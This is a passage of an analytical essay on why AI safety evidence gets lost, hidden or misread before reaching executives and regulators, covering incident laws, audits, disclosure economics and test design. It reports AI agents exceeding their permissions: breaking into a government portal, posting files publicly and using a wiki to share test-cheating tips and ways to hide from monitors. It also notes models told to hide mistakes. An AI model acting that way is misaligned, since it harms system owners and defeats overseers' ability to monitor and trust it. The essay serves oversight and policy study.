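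A first warning needs very few facts, although wanting to get them right is a respectable motive. On 12 August, OpenAI could have given the agency the date and the name of the system, then sent the technical details later. Instead, it emailed a fairly detailed message to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The email described how the model had made the server carry out instructions without a password, and offered a briefing. Its contents were quite usable, but OpenAI had not made sure anyone was expecting it.

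Services Australia could repair the portal but had no power over OpenAI's models. Ministers could propose restrictions on those models, but the Prime Minister's office didn't hear about the breach until 92 days after it happened. OpenAI's delays account for most of that time, but the last nine days of delay were within the government.

Another incident tested how safety evidence reaches the European Commission. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers, as a message board. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) reports 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. The agents shared answers, ways to cheat on tests and ways to hide their behaviour from human monitors.

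On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI. Its spokesman said such reports were "not just a tick-box", according to CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, but he didn't say when this one arrived. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported promptly or only after the story became public.

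After the Hugging Face attack, U.S. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI asking whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Legislators who receive a refusal, unlike those who receive a false denial, know that the question is still open. But the refusal left them without evidence that, by Reuters' account, people at OpenAI already had.

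### From the company to the public

The public learned about the wiki from a group of independent researchers, who found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents. They published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI then confirmed the incident.

It is less clear how long OpenAI had known. Reuters' sources said that officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face attack. The researchers noticed that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after people or systems connected with OpenAI visited the site, and inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down. If so, somebody at OpenAI, though perhaps not an executive, knew by early July, about nine weeks before the public did. The site's moderators had started deleting the pages in June, so they also had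 part of the evidence, perhaps without realising what it was.

OpenAI argued that the incident resembled cases of misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting them. The industry does lack a standard, and The Indian Express notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months late. But a company doesn't need a standard to tell a website's owner that its agents have been writing on the site for weeks. The resemblance to earlier cases is also a weak reason for not reporting the incident, because a repeated failure is more worrying than an isolated one.

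### Accidental loss and concealment

Evidence can fail to reach a decision maker by accident, or it can be concealed by someone who withholds or distorts it on purpose, knowing that the decision maker would want it. The decision maker can't tell which happened, because the original evidence doesn't arrive in either case. An investigator has to establish whether the person holding the evidence understood it, knew whom to tell and had the means to tell them.

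By this test, the first 54 days and the last nine days of the Medicare case look like accidental loss. The 29 days in between were a deliberate delay, though Kwon's explanation isn't an admission of concealment, and the tabled documents don't establish what OpenAI's executives were thinking. Toner and Reuters' sources both describe concealment, but the company disputes Toner's account and denies at least part of what the sources claim.

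Safety evidence in companies often arrives too late even though nobody has lied. A lawyer may advise against putting a suspicion in writing because it could be wrong and a court might one day read it. An executive may keep a finding confidential until after a launch, honestly intending to share it then. A company that wants to be safe therefore can't rely only on hiring honest people, because they also respond to legal and commercial pressure.

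### Evidence that arrives but isn't understood

A chief executive may receive a complete and accurate report and still not understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a way to check for this understanding. Two of its authors had reviewed DeepMind's safety case. The paper starts from the observation that a good safety case used to show that the people who wrote it understood the system. This inference is becoming less reliable, because companies are in a hurry and AI models can write coherent documents that nobody has thought through.

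They propose two documents. The first, an "Understanding Basis", explains why the available analysis is good enough for a particular decision. Its authors must show that the argument is coherent, rests on evidence and fits with what outsiders know. They must also identify simplifications that aren't literally true, show that these are "true enough" for the decision, and look for signs that the argument seems coherent only because someone has left out awkward facts or glossed over dissent.

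The decision maker then writes a "Personal Understanding Statement", which claims that they understand the analysis well enough to decide. It covers four subjects, namely the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. For each subject the decision maker should be able to do five things:

- reason from the evidence to the main conclusions
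- explain the argument in their own words
- predict how it would change if the evidence or the use of the system changed
- challenge it by finding plausible objections
- revise it, or say why no revision would support the decision.

Barrett and colleagues suggest tests that are hard to bluff through. The decision maker might have to retell part of the formal argument as a story, defend it without help from an AI model, or respond to a plausible AI-written analysis that contains a logical flaw. In the invented sandbox case, an examiner could give the chief executive a summary with the false claim that 100 clean runs prove the model will never try to escape. If he accepts the claim, he hasn't understood what the runs can show. The examiner could also ask how the safety argument would change if the model had been trying to escape rather than fixing the network.

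Nobody can understand every detail of a frontier model, so the statement allows the decision maker to defer to experts, but the decision maker must explain why that trust is justified. The statement also lists what the decision maker doesn't understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item. The chief executive may not need to know how a monitor works internally if he knows how often it misses things. If he doesn't know why reviewers dismissed the lines in the log, and the decision depends on it, he has to find out, justify relying on someone else or delay the decision.

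The proposal is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They were able to apply it, and doing so led them to change both the system and the decision. They designed tests but didn't give them to anyone, so nobody knows whether the tests can identify a decision maker who doesn't understand. An executive could also rehearse the answers.

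Deciding who would mark the test is harder. A safety manager is unlikely to fail the chief executive who appointed her, so the examiner would probably have to report to the board or work for somebody else. Even an imperfect test would leave a useful record. If an executive's written answers showed that he understood a danger before accepting it, an investigator could later classify the evidence as overridden rather than mistaken.

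### Escalation rules

The simplest remedy inside a company is an escalation rule, which specifies what employees must report, to whom and how quickly. OpenAI's monitoring now treats some unauthorised uploads as "P0", the highest priority. In the case Mediafax describes, agents that were meant to build a spreadsheet together couldn't open each other's files, so they posted the spreadsheet on a public site. An engineer might have dismissed this as a clumsy workaround for a faulty file system, and a fixed priority gives engineers less discretion to do so.

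There is little direct evidence on how well such rules work in AI companies, but hospitals have tried something similar. The MERIT trial of medical emergency teams, published in 2005, involved 23 Australian hospitals. Staff at 12 of them received fixed criteria, such as a very slow pulse, for calling a team to a patient's bedside. They called 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 at the other hospitals. Yet the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was about the same in both groups. Staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went into intensive care.

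The trial suggests that a written rule leads people to give more warnings, but not necessarily in the cases that matter. An AI company would have to look for warnings that nobody gave, for example by taking a random sample of logs that show serious problems and checking how far up the company each one was reported.

### Duties to report incidents

Laws can require companies to tell governments about some incidents, whatever their managers would prefer.

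| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice allows two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
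| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |

The European deadlines come from the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. Nolan mistakenly attributes them to Article 55 itself. The code gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for other serious harm. These periods begin when developers learn that their model was involved, so a company that doesn't investigate may never face a deadline.

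The definitions also leave out many incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that a wiki full of agents isn't clearly a security breach or a serious harm. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the American transparency laws wouldn't cover these events either. In California, loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts if it gets around the developer's controls and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Agents sharing tips on how to cheat may not meet either criterion.

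This is a serious gap, because incidents that hurt nobody are often the best chance to learn before someone is hurt. Aviation has a separate system for near misses. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, in return for some protection from penalties. They have filed around two million reports. This shows that people will report near misses when it is safe to do so, but not how many accidents the reports prevented.

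It is too early to judge the AI laws by their results. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, and on 1 September it confirmed it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. OpenAI reported the wiki incident in Europe, where it may have had a duty to do so, but declined to answer the American legislators, to whom it had no such duty. This is consistent with the law having an effect, but a single case with an unknown reporting date doesn't prove it. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome this.

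### Protection for people who speak up

A duty to report does little if managers decide that nothing reportable has happened and everyone who disagrees is afraid to say so. California's law forbids retaliation against employees who work on critical safety risks and report a serious danger or a breach of the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Since August 2026, the EU's existing whistleblower protections have covered reports of breaches of the AI Act.

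These protections depend largely on what the law already treats as wrong or dangerous. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower protection is insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An engineer who had told a journalist about the wiki might have had trouble showing that OpenAI had broken any law.

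The best evidence on whistleblowing comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 17% of them to light, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator. But in 82% of the cases with a named employee, that employee said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. It may be harder to blow the whistle on a dangerous model than on false accounts, because experts can honestly disagree about whether the evidence shows that a model is dangerous.

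### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

Outsiders who can read the raw logs don't have to wait for anyone's summary, but how much they learn depends on the conditions of their access. When OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face attack, it limited them to roughly a week of events and a few days in its offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups also have to stay on good terms with the company, because it can end their access at any time.

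An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much this dependence can matter. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and chose and paid the auditors themselves. In the experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), a random group of factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that somebody might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution.

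AI evaluation can copy the payment and the random assignment more easily than the repeat measurements, because two competent evaluators may interpret the same chain of thought differently, whereas a pollution reading can be checked with another instrument. Few groups can do the work, so random assignment would have a small pool to draw from. Neither California's law nor New York's requires outside audits. The EU's code of practice calls for independent evaluations, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

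The embedded evaluators that OpenAI announced in November 2026 should see more than the three who examined the attack. An evaluator present during training can also raise an alarm in time to affect it. The arrangement is too new to have shown results, and OpenAI still controls their access.

Banking regulators have long placed examiners inside large banks, with mixed success. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. He found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks and too reluctant to speak up. Those examiners had legal powers that METR and Apollo lack, so embedded AI evaluators may find it even harder to press an unwelcome point. It would help to rotate evaluators between companies and give them the right to take findings straight to the board or a regulator.

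### OpenAI's reports on misalignment

On 16 September 2026, twelve days after the wiki story appeared, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary procedure for disclosing misalignment. Any employee can flag an incident. Investigators then ask what happened, what they still don't know, whether the incident affected anyone outside the company and whether to make it public. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little more investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify someone else, go on a "slow track" with no fixed timetable.

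The deadlines are a large improvement on past practice. OpenAI published six incidents with the framework, several of which it had discovered 114 days earlier, on 25 May. It now also intends to publish some reports before fixing the behaviour they describe, which removes a convenient reason for waiting.

The slow track is the weak point because the most serious cases are likely to end up there. None of the six reports covered the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had documented at least five weeks before. There was a decent reason to withhold it, since Services Australia had confirmed the flaw in its portal only the day before and publicity might have attracted other attackers. But without a deadline, a company could also use the slow track simply to avoid bad news. OpenAI could set a date by which it must either publish a case or tell the public that it exists.

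Senior safety and alignment leaders at OpenAI decide which incidents deserve further investigation, so the procedure protects better against accidental loss than against concealment by those leaders. OpenAI has said that it wants more objective criteria and that it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

### Security, trade secrets and noise

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed account of how an agent broke into a system can teach criminals to do the same. But the system's owner needs the technical details at once, while the public can wait until the owner has repaired the flaw. The risk of copying justified keeping the Medicare details out of the newspapers in August, but it did not justify withholding them from Services Australia.

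Trade secrets raise a similar difficulty. A training log may reveal methods that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a company that expects its rivals to read its reports will write vague ones. Regulators can partly solve this by keeping reports confidential, as California does by exempting incident reports from its public records law. But the public must then rely on the regulator's competence, and the evidence will still go unused if officials lack the staff to understand it.

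The objection about noise is probably the strongest. Mother Jones, citing Axios, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models got past monitors or other safeguards. Most of the results aren't public, and the incidents aren't known to have caused tangible harm. Suppose a company has 20,000 such incidents, of which 20 are serious, and its reviewers forward 95% of the serious ones and 1% of the rest to executives. The executives would receive about 219 reports, of which only 19, or 9%, would be serious. They might stop paying attention after reading a few dozen harmless ones.

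Sending fewer reports would make each one more likely to be read, but the company would also miss more of the 20. Sending different amounts to different people would work better. The chief executive might see the ten worst cases each week, along with the total number and a random sample of those the reviewers dismissed. The sample would show whether the reviewers were dismissing anything important.

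The company could give regulators and the public a count of each type of incident and the number of runs it checked. OpenAI warned that its six reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs. The rates at which GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra generated instructions to themselves to hide mistakes fit on one line and reveal no trade secrets.

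## Why each kind needs a different remedy

A company can improve its tests and still miss a danger because nobody passes on the results, or it can get every result to the chief executive on time when the results are wrong. An invented example with simple numbers shows how much each failure matters and how little it can help to fix only one.

### An invented release decision

A chief executive has to decide whether to release an AI system. One in five systems of this type is unsafe. Releasing a safe system gains 1, releasing an unsafe one loses 9, and holding the system back gives 0. These values count benefits and harms to everyone, not only to the company. If the probability that the system is unsafe is p, releasing it is worth on average

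(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p

Release is therefore worthwhile only if the risk is below 10%. With no test, the risk (p) is 20% and release is worth −1.0, so a chief executive who knows he has no evidence should hold the release.

Suppose the company now gets a sound test, which flags 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. Every flag reaches the chief executive, and he releases a system unless he hears that it was flagged. Out of 100 such systems, he releases 72 of the 80 safe ones and 2 of the 20 unsafe ones. The policy is worth (72 − 2 × 9) / 100, or +0.54 per system. The risk that a system that passes is unsafe is 2 in 74, or 2.7%.

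If the test really flags only 40% of unsafe systems, perhaps because the models detect that they are being tested, he releases 12 unsafe systems instead of 2, and the value falls to −0.36. He still believes that a system that passes has a 2.7% chance of being unsafe, but the true figure is 12 in 84, or 14.3%.

Suppose instead that the test is sound, but half the flags never reach him, and he assumes a system passed if he hears nothing. The test flags 18 unsafe systems and 8 safe ones, but he hears about only 9 of the unsafe ones and 4 of the safe ones. He releases 76 safe systems and 11 unsafe ones, and the policy is worth −0.23.

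| Unsafe systems the test flags | Flags that arrive | Safe systems released, per 100 | Unsafe systems released, per 100 | Value per system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No test, everything released | – | 80 | 20 | −1.00 |
| 90% | All | 72 | 2 | +0.54 |
| 40% | All | 72 | 12 | −0.36 |
| 90% | Half | 76 | 11 | −0.23 |
| 40% | Half | 76 | 16 | −0.68 |
| No test, everything held | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

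A company with both faults loses 0.68 per system. Repairing only the test cuts the loss to 0.23, and repairing only the reporting cuts it to 0.36, so either way release is still worse than holding. The chief executive stops an unsafe system only if the test flags it and the flag is delivered. With both faults, this happens for 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, of the unsafe systems. A better test raises this to 45%, better reporting raises it to 40%, and the two together raise it to 90%.

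The company could therefore spend a year improving its tests, succeed, and still do harm by relying on them. With perfect reporting, releasing a system that passes is better than holding it only if this test flags at least 60% of unsafe systems. With the sound test, releasing is still better as long as no more than about 35% of the flags are lost.

Knowing about a fault is valuable even without knowing how to fix it. A chief executive who learned that the test was weak, or that half the flags never arrived, would see that the risk after a pass or a silence was above 10%. He would then hold, which restores the value to 0. In the company with both faults, this knowledge gains 0.68, more than repairing the test alone (0.45) or the reporting alone (0.32). But holding forever gives up the 0.54 that a sound test with good reporting would earn, so the company still has a reason to make the repairs.

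These results depend on the stakes. If the loss from releasing an unsafe system were 3 instead of 9, releasing everything untested would be worth +0.2, and even the policy with both faults would be worth +0.28. A poor test is better than none when failures do little harm and a company can reverse them.

The company may also lose by holding back a release. If it lost 0.5 from a delay because customers went to a rival, it would consider release worthwhile at any risk below 15%. It could then release even knowing that the true risk after a pass was 14.3%, which would be a case of overridden evidence. But the rival would gain much of that 0.5, so the rest of the world would have less reason to accept the risk.

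### Why silence is ambiguous

The chief executive in the example can protect himself against lost flags, without having to find them, by asking for a report whatever the result and releasing a system only when an explicit pass arrives. A lost report then leads to a delay instead of a release. Even if half of all reports go missing, this policy is worth +0.27 with the sound test, compared with −0.23 when he treats silence as a pass. The policy doesn't make up for a weak test, though. If the test flags only 40% of unsafe systems, the value is −0.18.

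Silence is harder to interpret when the sender has a motive for it. A simple economic argument suggests that the motive shouldn't matter, because people will assume the worst about anyone who says nothing. Smith illustrates this in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent students average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 does better by revealing theirs. Those still silent then average 2.45, and the process repeats until nearly everyone has revealed their grades.

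In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) offered theories of why this doesn't always happen. He studied managers who withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the company's share price but not its future earnings. In the relevant theory, some managers have no information and can't prove that they have none. Investors can't tell them from managers who are hiding bad news, so they treat both groups as a mixture.

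In the grades example, suppose a fraction p of students have lost their transcripts. A student with a transcript reveals it if the grade is above a threshold T, which satisfies

T = [p × μ + (1 − p) × F × m] / [p + (1 − p) × F]

where μ is the average grade of all students, F is the share of grades below T, and m is the average of those low grades. The right-hand side is the average grade of everyone who stays silent. A student exactly at the threshold gains nothing by speaking and loses nothing by keeping quiet.

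Bad evidence is easier to hide when having no evidence is common. If half the students have lost their transcripts, T is about 2.83, and 41% of those who still have one hide it. If only a tenth have lost them, T falls to 2.48, and 24% of the rest hide theirs.

A regulator who hears nothing from an AI developer likewise can't tell how worrying the silence is without knowing how often developers test. Suppose developers in the invented example test half their systems with the sound test, report every pass and hide every flag. Of 100 systems, 50 are untested, including 10 unsafe ones. The test flags 13 of the other 50, including 9 unsafe ones. The regulator hears nothing about these 63 systems, of which 19, or 30%, are unsafe. That share would be 54% if developers tested nine systems in ten, and 21% if they tested one in ten.

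The managers in Dye's model are more calculating than most people. Smith points out that real managers often disclose bad news, and that the basic models assume managers care only about the short-term share price. A real company may also want a reputation for honesty or fear a lawsuit.

People who receive safety evidence may not be sceptical enough when they hear nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. A chief executive who decides on a few major releases a year gets very little such feedback, so taking silence for a pass is a fairly realistic mistake.

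A register of tests would help readers distinguish undelivered evidence from missing evidence. The developer would list each test before starting it and later record that it had finished, even if the details stayed confidential. An entry without a result would suggest undelivered evidence, while no entry would suggest that nobody had run the test. Leading medical journals adopted a similar rule in 2005, when they began refusing to publish new clinical trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance. A register works only if somebody can check for unlisted tests, for example by comparing it with the company's computing records.

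### Disclosure rules that discourage testing

Compulsory disclosure, the obvious remedy for hidden results, can lead to fewer results. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that when testing is free, sellers will test a product and disclose the result if disclosure is voluntary, but may not test if it is compulsory. Under voluntary disclosure, customers assume that a silent seller is hiding a bad result, so the seller might as well test and publish. When the law makes sellers disclose whatever they know, an honest seller can stay silent only by not testing. Customers then take silence as a sign that the seller didn't test, which is much less damaging than seeming to hide a bad result.

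The invented release decision shows how this could happen in AI. Suppose the company earns 1 from any release and pays for none of the harm. A regulator requires it to disclose any test results and blocks any system that the test flags. The sound test flags 26 systems in 100, so testing cuts the company's average earnings from 1 to 0.74 per system. The company skips the test, and everyone together loses 1.0 per system. If the regulator also blocks untested systems, the company earns 0.74 by testing and nothing otherwise, so it tests, and everyone together gains 0.54 per system.

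In this example, the disclosure rule alone isn't worse than having no rule, because a company that could hide its flags would have released the systems anyway. The rule would be worse if the company would have used a private result to fix the system.

Most real tests are expensive, which changes the argument. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, because they can profit from good news and keep quiet about bad news. Compulsory disclosure reduces that incentive, and Shavell considered it socially desirable for sellers. Buyers may need to be allowed to keep silent, since otherwise they might not look for useful information at all. An AI developer releasing a product is a seller, so the article supports disclosure rules for developers.

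Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, applied a similar analysis to dangerous products. In their model a firm can pay to learn h, the harm its product is likely to cause. Under compulsory disclosure, the information is worth

E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

to the firm, where π is its profit when customers know the risk and E means the average. This is positive because the firm can adjust its price to the risk, so some firms will still test. They test less than under voluntary disclosure, where a firm can bury a bad result among the silence of firms that never tested.

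Polinsky and Shavell found that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure makes better use of the information firms have, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to gather more. But the advantage of voluntary disclosure in their model comes from the additional good news that reaches customers. A safety regulator mostly needs the bad news, so this is a weak argument for making disclosure voluntary for AI developers. The model also assumes that the harm falls on customers, who will pay less for a risky product. When the harm falls on other people, the developer has even less commercial reason to find out about it.

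Developers often have suspicions before they test. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, give the example of a homeowner who suspects there is water under her house. If she must tell buyers what a surveyor finds, she may prefer not to hire one and let buyers assume her house is average. When the information is useful because it lets someone repair a defect, compulsory disclosure can lead the wrong people to investigate. Owners of good houses hire surveyors to distinguish themselves, while owners of bad houses, where a survey would be most useful, don't. An AI company whose staff have seen a few worrying transcripts is much like the owner of a bad house.

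Evidence that AI developers behave this way is mostly indirect. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers may be reluctant to reveal stress-test results that show weak safeguards. That reluctance would lead to undelivered evidence if disclosure is voluntary, and could lead to missing evidence if it is compulsory.

Requiring both testing and disclosure is the most direct solution. Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure would be desirable if a government could perfectly regulate how firms gather information, but they doubt that regulators know enough. American bicycle makers have to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the cables last. Mattress makers have to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous. A required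 AI test will probably have similar gaps, and a developer has little reason to test more than it requires.

If developers choose the test, they may disclose only whether they passed. According to *Test Design*, an economic analysis of certification, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and a higher standard for passing would make the market better informed. Regulators could therefore set the standard and require developers to report their scores as well as whether they passed, and an independent evaluator could add tests the developers haven't seen.

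Another approach is to weaken the incentive to avoid finding bad news. Bar-Gill and Porat suggest requiring a seller to disclose what she knows, but only after the sale. This encourages more investigation than requiring disclosure before the sale and, unlike voluntary disclosure, still gets bad news to the buyer. A buyer who learns about termites after the sale can usually still treat them, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. In AI, it would be safer to delay only the public report and immediately tell the body that can stop the release. Fear of being stopped would still discourage developers from testing voluntarily, so the delay would have to be combined with a duty to test.

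Outsiders can also run tests that a developer would prefer not to run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith, provided they disclose their findings responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. This would include protection from account suspension. Developers could promise much of this by contract without waiting for a new law.

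*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers may be more willing to let evaluators work inside the company if little becomes public, but that the public may then be wrongly reassured by the mere existence of a review. It describes a compromise in which the evaluators publish a summary of what they examined, what access they had, what they found and what remains uncertain. The developer can correct factual errors and ask for redactions, but the evaluators keep editorial control.

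### Tests that publication spoils

Disclosure can also make a sound test misleading. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark* is a standardised test of how well models resist prompts designed to get past their safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) explains that outsiders need to see the methods and evidence to trust the scores, but that publishing the exact prompts can help attackers. Publishing them also makes it harder to establish that developers didn't train their models on them.

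In the invented example, a leak could reduce the share of unsafe systems that the test flags from 90% to 40%. The policy would still be worth −0.36, even though the regulator would receive every result. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends publishing aggregate results while giving affected organisations and authorised reviewers controlled access to the details. The public then has to trust the reviewers, so it helps if the reviewers don't depend on the developer for money. Training a model against its monitor can also teach the model to hide the signal that the monitor detects, so developers should keep at least one good monitor out of training.

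### Repeating a flawed test

An executive who doubts a result may ask for the test to be run again. Like replication by another team, this can expose a fluke but not a flaw in the test itself. If the weak test in the invented example always gives the same result for the same system, the true risk after a second pass is still 14.3%. But an executive who thinks the test is sound and the runs are independent will lower his estimate of the risk from 2.7% after one pass to 0.3% after two and 0.03% after three.

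In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) showed that more agreement can even be a bad sign. They used police line-up experiments in which witnesses failed 48% of the time to identify a culprit who was present, and estimated that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. Each identification by an independent witness should therefore make guilt more likely. But if 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%.

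Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses provide less evidence of guilt than three. Witnesses in a fair line-up make so many mistakes that ten are unlikely to all identify the right person, so bias becomes a more plausible explanation. Gunn and colleagues found a similar idea in ancient Jewish law, under which a court acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to condemn him to death.

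The same reasoning applies to safety tests. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the sound test in the invented example has a fault that makes it pass everything, and that its other errors are independent from run to run.

| Clean runs in a row | Risk if there can't be a fault | Risk allowing for the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 1.7% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 3.2% |
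| 30 | Practically zero | 12.2% |

Three clean runs would justify a release, but 30 wouldn't, because so many passes suggest that the test may be switched off. A working test wrongly flags a safe system in 10% of runs, so even a safe system would pass 30 in a row only about 4% of the time. Somebody should check that the test is on before the release goes ahead. If a working test never raised false alarms, a long series of passes wouldn't be suspicious, but the risk would still level off at about 1.2% instead of approaching zero.

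Using several AI models as judges can be another way of repeating the same test. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared the verdicts of ten open-weight judges with known correct answers. They estimated the number of independent judges that would provide as much statistical information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was worth about 2.2, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions.

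Better judges don't necessarily solve this problem. Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of questions, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Although three different companies built them, together they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges.

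Adding weaker judges can provide more independent evidence without making the verdict more accurate. A mixed panel of 11 judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three leading models. The effective number of judges therefore measures how far to trust a panel's agreement, not which panel to use.

The money is better spent checking the judges on a small set of cases with trusted answers, as Hossain and colleagues recommend. In the invented example, the sound test would flag about 18 of 20 systems already known to be unsafe, and the weak one about 8. Rerunning the test on the new system could not reveal this difference.

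Assessors of ordinary software also need separate evidence that the tests and their scorer work before a run of successes can justify more confidence, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022).

### Alerts that bury other alerts

When a serious warning gets lost, managers naturally tell staff to report more, which can make the reports less useful. For example, American banks must report suspicious transactions to the government, which fines them for missing money laundering but not for reporting innocent customers. Takáts (2006) argued in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* that high fines lead banks to report transactions they barely suspect. In the extreme case, a bank that reports every transaction gives investigators no help in identifying the suspicious ones.

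Takáts pointed out that fines and reports had both risen in the United States while money laundering prosecutions had fallen, even though estimates of the amount laundered were stable. These trends fit his theory, but prosecutions could also have fallen for other reasons, such as criminals getting better at hiding money.

An AI company can get the same result by making its test more sensitive. Suppose the chief executive in the invented example has time to read 26 reports for every 100 systems, as many as the sound test produces. The safety team then lowers the threshold, so that the test flags 99% of unsafe systems but also 60% of safe ones. The chief executive now receives about 68 reports, reads 26 at random and treats the rest as passes. The value falls from +0.54 to −0.50, although the test flags more unsafe systems than before.

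If he read all 68 reports and held back every flagged system, the policy would still be worth only +0.30, because he would hold back most of the safe systems.

More pressure to report doesn't always make reports worse. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections. The banks reported more afterwards, especially when the authorities took further action, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. Inspectors can look at how a bank decides what to report, whereas a fine for a missed case mainly encourages it to report more. An AI regulator could likewise examine a sample of the incidents a developer chose not to report.

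Takáts proposed lower fines for missed cases and a small fee for each report, since every report leaves less attention for the others. He argued that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful, because investigators would then look harder and banks would be more likely to be caught if they missed something. This reasoning applies less well to AI, where one missed warning could matter enormously and a developer may have its own reasons to hide it.

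A fee could also discourage the one employee who has noticed something important. It would be better to limit urgent flags, perhaps to ten per team each month, while other reports remain free and go into a searchable record. Staff could exceed the limit by explaining why, and reviewers could track how often each team's urgent flags turned out to be serious.

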